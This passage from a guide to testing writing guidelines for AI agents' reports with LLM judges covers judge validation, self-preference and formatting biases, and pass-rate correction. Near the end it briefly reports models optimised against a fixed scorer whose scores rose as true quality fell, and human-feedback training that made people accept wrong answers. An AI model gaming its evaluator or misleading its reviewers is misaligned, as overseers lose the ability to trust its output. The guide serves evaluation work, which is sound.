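The designs differ enough to explain the conflict. From 800 pairs, Markowitz chose the 20 in which GPT-4's statement used many more common words than the human one. This is a good way to test whether common words help, but it is weak evidence about a typical pair. The human statements were also easier to improve on, because PNAS asks for text that scientists from other fields can follow, and most of the participants were presumably not scientists.

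Comprehension scores may depend as much on the questions as on the texts. Markowitz had a model write each question so that a reader of either version could answer it, so leaving out a fact couldn't lower the score. Guo and colleagues used the same three questions for all seven versions of a summary, so readers of a version that skipped the study's method would have lost a point. An agent's report can fail by being hard to follow or by omitting what the reader needs.

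Most of the gain Markowitz found came from the free summaries, which GPT-4 and GPT-4o marked. GPT-4 had also written half of the statements, and it may have favoured answers that resembled its own wording.

In the study by Chan and colleagues, readers of the AI summaries had also chatted about the topic, so the improvement can't be attributed to the summaries alone. Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice could also have helped. The results include only the 50 people who finished every stage, out of the 83 who completed the first.

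That study gives the clearest evidence that ratings can be a poor measure of comprehension. Readers rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities and, on average, understood them better. But individual readers' ratings had almost no relation to their comprehension, with no correlation above 0.08 in either direction. Even a judge trained to predict these ratings perfectly could barely predict which readers understood the text.

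### Checking a judge on your own texts

A team can't tell from these results whether its own judge works on its agents' reports, because agreement varies with the criterion, the kind of text and the readers. The team therefore needs to run a small test of its own.

A team can compare the judge with human readers on a labelled sample of texts. About 40 texts are enough to find serious problems. Half should come from runs with the guideline and half from runs without it. Some should be clearly bad, because a sample in which every text passes can't show whether the judge notices faults. Two people who resemble the intended readers answer each yes-or-no criterion for each text, without seeing the judge's answers or each other's. If they often disagree about a criterion, the team should reword it before blaming the judge.

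The team should check agreement separately for each criterion, because a single figure for the whole checklist can hide one useless criterion among seven good ones. For each criterion, it should look at the same four counts as in the kappa example, particularly the texts that people failed and the judge passed, and compare the judge's kappa with the kappa between the two people. These figures will be rough. If the judge agrees with a person on 32 of 40 texts, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 65% to 90%.

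A judge can agree with people on most texts and still be wrong about whether a guideline works. Suppose people pass 12 of the 20 baseline texts and 12 of the 20 texts written with the guideline, so the guideline made no difference. The judge gives the same verdicts, except that it also passes four more of the guideline texts because their sentences are short. It agrees with people on 36 of 40 texts, and its kappa is 0.78, a high score. But its pass rate rises from 60% without the guideline to 80% with it, and the whole increase comes from its errors. The team should therefore count the judge's errors separately for texts written with and without the guideline.

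If the judge fails on a criterion, examples of human verdicts may help. Zhao and colleagues gave their judge expert decisions on similar drafts, and its measured agreement with the experts on overall usefulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Randomly chosen examples helped less. A team that adds examples has to test the judge on new texts, because the examples contain the answers for the old ones.

**A few comprehension questions.** Someone who knows what the agent did should write two or three questions per text before reading either version. Otherwise it is easy to ask only about facts that one version happens to include. For the pull-request description about wrong dates, the questions could be:

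- Which records can still show the wrong date?
- Has anyone written the script that would correct them?

The draft says "A backfill should fix that", so its readers could easily answer yes to the second question. The correct answer is no, as the rewrite states. The choices should include "The text doesn't say", so that readers don't have to guess when a fact is missing.

Each person should read only one version of a text, because someone who has read one version will already know the answers when they read the other. Six colleagues could each read ten texts, five written with the guideline and five without, and answer two questions about each, giving 120 answers in total. Readers should be able to look back at the text while answering, as a reviewer would. The team can also time them to see whether one version takes longer to read, which doesn't require an eye tracker.

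A test this small can't detect a slight improvement, but it can reveal misunderstandings that the checklist doesn't cover. If several people wrongly believe that the script exists after reading a text the judge gave full marks, the checklist needs another criterion.

A language model can answer the questions first, as a quick filter. If it can't find an answer in the text, the fact is probably missing or hard to find. People still have to try the questions it can answer, because the model may correctly interpret terms that the readers don't know.

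## What goes wrong when one model grades another's prose?

LLM judges tend to favour their own writing, and many also favour heavy formatting or longer texts. These biases can distort tests of writing guidelines, because the guidelines change a text's style, formatting and length.

### Self-preference

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that yes-or-no criteria don't remove self-preference bias, even though they leave a judge less room for taste than a rating does. Twelve models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several versions of Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen 3, answered the same prompts and judged one another's answers.

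For two of the three sets of tasks, a program could check every criterion. IFEval contains instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with tests. So the researchers knew which criteria each answer failed, and could count how often a judge marked those criteria as met. They divided each judge's rate of wrong passes for its own answers by its rate for answers from other model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

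On the programming problems, six of the 12 judges were over 50% more likely to pass a failed answer if it was their own. GPT-5 was 20 times more likely, but 97% of its verdicts were right, so a fairly small number of errors can produce a ratio that high. A strong model's failures may also be harder to spot. But among answers of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still above 7 in three of four groups. The effect was much weaker on IFEval, where eleven judges were more likely to pass their own failures but only two of those results were statistically significant.

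The third set, HealthBench, consists of medical conversations with criteria that often need judgement. No program can check these, so the researchers used the majority vote of five judges as the reference. After they adjusted for each judge's general strictness, Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11 points too many out of 100, and GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 too many. The Llama judges did not favour themselves. The bias was stronger for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy, which matters for anyone scoring clarity. It was also stronger for criteria that describe a fault.

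Part of the cause may be that judges recognise their own style. Pombal and colleagues asked nine of the models whether they had written each text. On the programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for answers that a judge correctly recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't.

This could hide a real improvement from a guideline. If Claude writes and judges all the texts in a test, it may recognise its usual style in the baseline texts but not in those in Simplified Technical English, and so favour the baseline. The study didn't test guidelines, so this is only a possibility, but a team can avoid it by choosing a judge from a different model family than the agent.

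Using several judges also reduces the bias. When judges from five model families decided by majority vote, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20 to 4.2, and the ratio for Claude Sonnet's fell from 1.78 to 1.29. Some bias remains, partly because judges make the same mistakes. On criteria that every answer failed, where any pass was an error, the five judges agreed more often than chance would explain.

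Raising the reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference. Judging each criterion in a separate call made self-preference slightly worse than judging the whole list at once. Asking a judge to pick the better of two answers made it much worse, so a checklist is still safer.

### Formatting and length

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges for formatting and length bias between April and June 2025. The formatting test used 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and bullet points. The length test paired 50 short answers with versions that were nearly three times as long on average but were meant to add no new facts.

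The table gives the share of choices that went to markdown on 30 formatting pairs that people also judged. The length score is the share of choices for the longer text minus the share for the shorter one, so a positive score means the judge chose the longer text more often.

| Judge | Chose markdown | Length score | Length score with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | +0.40 | +0.40 |
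| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | −0.12 | +0.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | +0.44 | +0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 53% | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| Two people | 57% | – | – |

Four of the five judges chose markdown about 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did. But the human sample was only two people, one of them Soumik, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Soumik left out a third volunteer's responses because that person picked the first answer all 30 times. Even so, the gap for the Gemini judges is too large for the small sample to explain.

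Some of the preference may be reasonable. Across all 50 pairs, it was strongest for mathematics, factual questions and code, where lists and headings can help, and weakest for creative writing.

Making the judge reason step by step before its verdict reduced formatting bias most consistently. On a scale where 1 means always choosing markdown, this lowered Claude's score from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. A longer prompt that added scores for five qualities and repeated the comparison in the opposite order gave mixed results, and Claude's bias rose to 0.73. Soumik recommends giving both texts the same formatting before the judge sees them.

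For a guideline test, that means removing the markup from both sets of texts before scoring the wording. But layout is part of plain language, so if the guideline is meant to improve headings and lists, people should assess those in the original versions.

No remedy reliably reduced length bias. Step-by-step reasoning helped with formatting but made GPT-4o and Claude favor longer texts more. Some judges reward padding, but all five also responded to content. When Soumik cut good answers to about 40% of their length, each judge chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

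A judge that gives longer texts higher scores will underrate a guideline that shortens texts, and one that favors shorter texts will overrate it. The tester can check for either bias by padding a few texts and having the judge score them again. Criteria that check for particular facts should also help, because padding doesn't add missing facts.

### Order

Judges used to favour whichever text came first, but Soumik found almost no such bias when both texts were identical. Order still probably decided about one in ten of Gemini Pro's comparisons of real answers, even though neither position had a general advantage. When Soumik ran 400 pairs in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties, the model's ties rose from 12 to 54.

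Counting conflicting verdicts as ties lowered every judge's accuracy by 1.5 to 11 points on 200 pairs in which one answer was clearly better but the other had superficial appeal. The rule discarded the correct verdict that the judge had given in one order. It is still sensible for testing guidelines, where missing a real improvement is less harmful than reporting a false one. A checklist that scores each text separately avoids the problem.

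### Telling a judge to be harsh

When a judge gives nearly every text top marks, an obvious fix is to ask it to mark more strictly. Overton tried this in *LLM-as-a-Judge*. GPT-OSS 120B first rated 400 short explanations from each of four models, scoring nine qualities from 1 to 5. Overton then added three lines to the judge's prompt, beginning with "Act as an extremely harsh, but fair evaluator."

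After the change, coherence scores dropped and spread out. The average had been between 4.84 and 4.89 for all four models. It fell to between 4.31 and 4.50 for three of them and to 3.63 for the fourth, GPT-OSS, which was also the judge. The judge had become hardest on its own writing, the opposite of self-preference. Relevance stayed at 5.00 for almost every model, so harsher grading didn't remove that ceiling effect.

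Overton didn't compare the scores with human ones, so we can't tell whether the harsh judge found real faults or just took off marks. If the normal prompt passes everything, a harsh one is worth trying on spare texts. The harsh prompt is effectively a new judge, so the team then has to check its scores against human ones again and use it for both sets of texts.

### When the judge knows the jargon

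A judge may pass an unclear text because it understands terms that the reader doesn't. Language models are trained on technical writing from many fields, so they may have no trouble with "backfill" or "idempotent". Besides understanding the text, the judge has to estimate what the reader would find hard.

Two studies give indirect evidence of this. *JRE-L* (2025) describes a system that writes science journalism for the general public. Its developers first had a model rate the articles' readability, but the results were poor. They suspected that models and people find different things difficult. They switched to a smaller, weaker model that reads an article and takes notes. If the notes are incomplete, another model uses them to suggest changes to the article.

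*Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) had six open-weight models rate abstracts published at a leading AI conference between 1987 and 2024. The ratings were roughly flat for decades and rose after 2022, while readability formulas showed a steady decline in readability. The models may have missed an increase in jargon, or the formulas may have penalised terms that the conference's readers know.

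Neither study tests the explanation directly. To do that, researchers would give people texts with specialist terms, ask them what the terms mean, and check whether the judge passes the texts they misunderstood. Llama 3.3 70B gave an abstract full of abbreviations 1 out of 5 for readability, which is some evidence against the idea that judges generally fail to detect jargon.

How hard prose is to grade may depend on what the judge has to know about the reader. Rao and Callison-Burch found that LLM judges came closest to human raters when the grade descriptions referred to something visible in the text. When the grade depended on knowing about a group of writers, such as learners of English, the LLM judges all erred in the same direction. By the same logic, "a sales manager would find this clear" is a hard criterion to apply, because the judge has to guess what sales managers know.

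The team can make judging easier by giving the judge a list of terms the reader knows and asking it to name every other specialist term and quote its explanation. The list has to come from real readers. A weaker model can serve as a rough stand-in for a reader, as in JRE-L, but it may misunderstand different words than a person would.

### Finding out what a judge responds to

A tester can damage one feature of a good text at a time and see how much the score falls. Moëll (2026) did this in *What is Good?* with five passages by famous novelists, such as the opening of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Moëll wrote six worse versions of each by hand. In the version with simpler words, for instance, "spiteful" became "mean". DeepSeek R1 scored every version out of 10 in five separate runs, and a second model, QwQ, scored them once.

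| What changed | Average loss, DeepSeek R1 | Average loss, QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler words | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| No imagery | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Uniform short sentences | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Neutral voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Simpler sentence structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| Everything at once | 5.64 | 3.80 |

DeepSeek's explanations often cited precise word choice as a strength, but simpler words barely affected its scores. A judge's explanations therefore don't reliably show what raises its scores.

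Shorter and simpler sentences lowered the scores far more, although a plain-language guideline asks for them. A judge with a general prompt about good writing might therefore mark a text down for following the guideline. We can't be sure this applies to agents' reports, because Moëll asked about literary quality. DeepSeek had also recognised the source of at least three of the passages, which may have raised some scores. The drops in score aren't strictly comparable, since swapping a few words changes a passage less than rewriting it in a neutral voice. No human readers scored the same versions, so people might have reacted in the same way.

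The method also works with additions. *HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that common ways of using LLM judges on Chinese writing are vulnerable to disturbances such as repetition.

For an agent's summaries, a team could make these changes to ten good texts:

| Change | What the judge should do |
|---|---|
| Replace an explained term with an unexplained one | Fail the criterion on specialist terms |
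| Move the result to the last sentence | Fail the criterion on the first sentence |
| Delete the sentence on which records are still wrong | Fail the criterion on that fact |
| Call one part of the program by two names | Fail the criterion on names |
| Add bold labels and bullet points | Change nothing |
| Repeat a fact in different words | Change nothing, unless a criterion covers length |

The first four changes test whether the judge detects faults, and the last two test whether it reacts to things it should ignore. The team needs no human labels for this, because it knows what it changed. But deliberate faults are usually more obvious than real ones, so a judge that catches all of them can still miss the faults in an agent's own writing.

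### How a judge's errors create a false uplift

Suppose a share t of the texts are truly clear. The judge passes a share s of the clear texts and a share f of the unclear ones. Then

observed pass rate = s·t + f·(1 − t)

Now suppose a guideline makes no text clearer, so t is 0.60 with and without it. The judge passes 95% of clear texts in both sets. But the guideline adds tidy bullet points, and the judge passes 30% of the unclear texts instead of 20%.

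| | Baseline | With the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Clear texts that pass | 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 | 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 |
| Unclear texts that pass | 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08 | 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 |
| Observed pass rate | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The test shows an uplift of 4 points that doesn't exist. If s and f had stayed the same, the judge could only have shrunk a real uplift. The observed uplift would have been the real uplift multiplied by s − f, so 10 points would have appeared as 7.5. A harsher prompt usually lowers both s and f, and helps only if s − f grows.

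Real scorers can have this fault and still look accurate. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then used different follow-up prompts to press them for an answer. An automatic scorer flagged replies that made unsupported claims, with an overall F1 of 0.916. But depending on the prompt, it wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 33.3% of the acceptable replies, although chance could explain some of that spread.

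In a separate check of 300 matched cases, the scorer's labels showed one prompt raising the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points. A second model's reference labels showed an increase of only 2.3 points, which could easily be chance. The second model isn't necessarily right, but a conclusion that depends on which model does the grading is not safe to report.

### Correcting the pass rate

If people label some of the texts, the team can estimate s and f and solve the equation for t:

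t = (observed pass rate − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which comes from medical testing, and shows how to calculate a confidence interval for the result. In the example, the baseline gives (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.60 and the guideline texts give (0.69 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 0.60, so the false uplift disappears.

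The false uplift disappears only because each set has its own f. If the team measures the judge's error rates on baseline texts and applies those error rates to both sets, the second result becomes (0.69 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.653, and the false uplift grows from 4 points to 5.3.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found the same problem with real coding agents. Judges compared 20 pairs of agent versions on whether they had fixed 250 software faults, and the projects' tests gave the reference answer. The judges' uncorrected estimates of the difference between two versions were off by 3.8 points. Correcting the newer version's score with error rates from the older one raised the error to 19.5 points.

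The correction also needs many labels. With 48 labelled replies per prompt, Crayton got a corrected difference of 3.2 points, but the 95% interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference between error rates of around 20% and 30% takes about 292 negative cases per condition. The negative cases in the example above are the unclear texts, which make up 40% of each set, so the team would need to label about 730 texts per set.

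A small team won't do that. If it labels 20 texts per set and the judge passes two of the eight unclear ones, the measured error rate on unclear texts is 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 59%. A check this small can expose a very bad judge, but it can't correct a 4-point error.

The formula breaks down when a judge can hardly tell good texts from bad. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports an average s − f of 0.05 for judging whether code was correct. Dividing by 0.05 turns a one-point error in the observed pass rate into a 20-point error.

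Most teams would do better to use human labels for a direct comparison. People label the baseline text and the text written with the guidelines for the same tasks, and the team checks whether their labels show the improvement that the judge reported. If the results differ, the team should go with the human labels, however many texts the judge has scored.

### Revising a guideline against one judge

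A team that repeatedly edits a guideline and always keeps the highest-scoring version will gradually fit the guideline to the judge. The score rises when an edit makes texts clearer, but it also rises when an edit only makes the judge more likely to accept unclear texts.

Luck also inflates the winner's score. If ten versions are equally good, and chance moves each score independently with a standard deviation of 4 points, the top-scoring version will look about 6 points better than it is, on average. Testing the winner on new tasks corrects for luck. But if the judge scores text with bold headings higher, it will do so on the new tasks too, so new tasks alone don't reveal that a guideline's gain comes from the judge's bias.

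The clearest evidence comes from earlier work, cited by Li, in which developers trained a model against a fixed automatic scorer. The score kept rising after the true quality had begun to fall. Editing a guideline by hand ten times optimizes for the score much less than training does, so the effect should be smaller. It could be large if an agent rewrites the guideline hundreds of times and sees the judge's score after each attempt.

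The team can write 12 criteria, use eight while revising the guideline and save four for a final test. The test only works if whoever edits the guideline, whether a person or an agent, hasn't seen those four. If the pass rate on the eight rises from 60% to 85% while the rate on the four stays at 60%, the guideline has probably been fitted to the eight criteria. Once someone edits the guideline in response to the saved criteria, they can no longer serve as an independent test. Saving criteria also doesn't remove a bias that affects all 12, such as a bias toward markdown.

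The team should use a second judge, from a different model family than both the agent and the first judge, only on the final version. If the guideline raises the first judge's score by 15 points and the second's by 2, the team has probably fitted it to the first judge's preferences. Agreement between the judges is weaker evidence that the guideline works, because judges from different families share many errors.

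In every round, a person should read a few pairs of texts without knowing which version of the guideline produced each one. They should pay most attention to texts that newly pass, because wrong passes make the guideline look more effective than it is. The sample should also include a few random texts, because difficult cases alone give a misleading error rate. In one of Crayton's conditions, 67% of the scorer's flags were right in a sample weighted towards difficult cases, compared with 96% in a balanced one.

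People can be fooled too. Li also cites a study in which training a model on human feedback made people more likely to accept its wrong answers. So the spot check should ask readers about the facts, such as which records can still show the wrong date, as well as which text reads better. If readers do no better with the latest version than with an earlier, shorter one, the team should keep the shorter one, even if the judge scores it lower.
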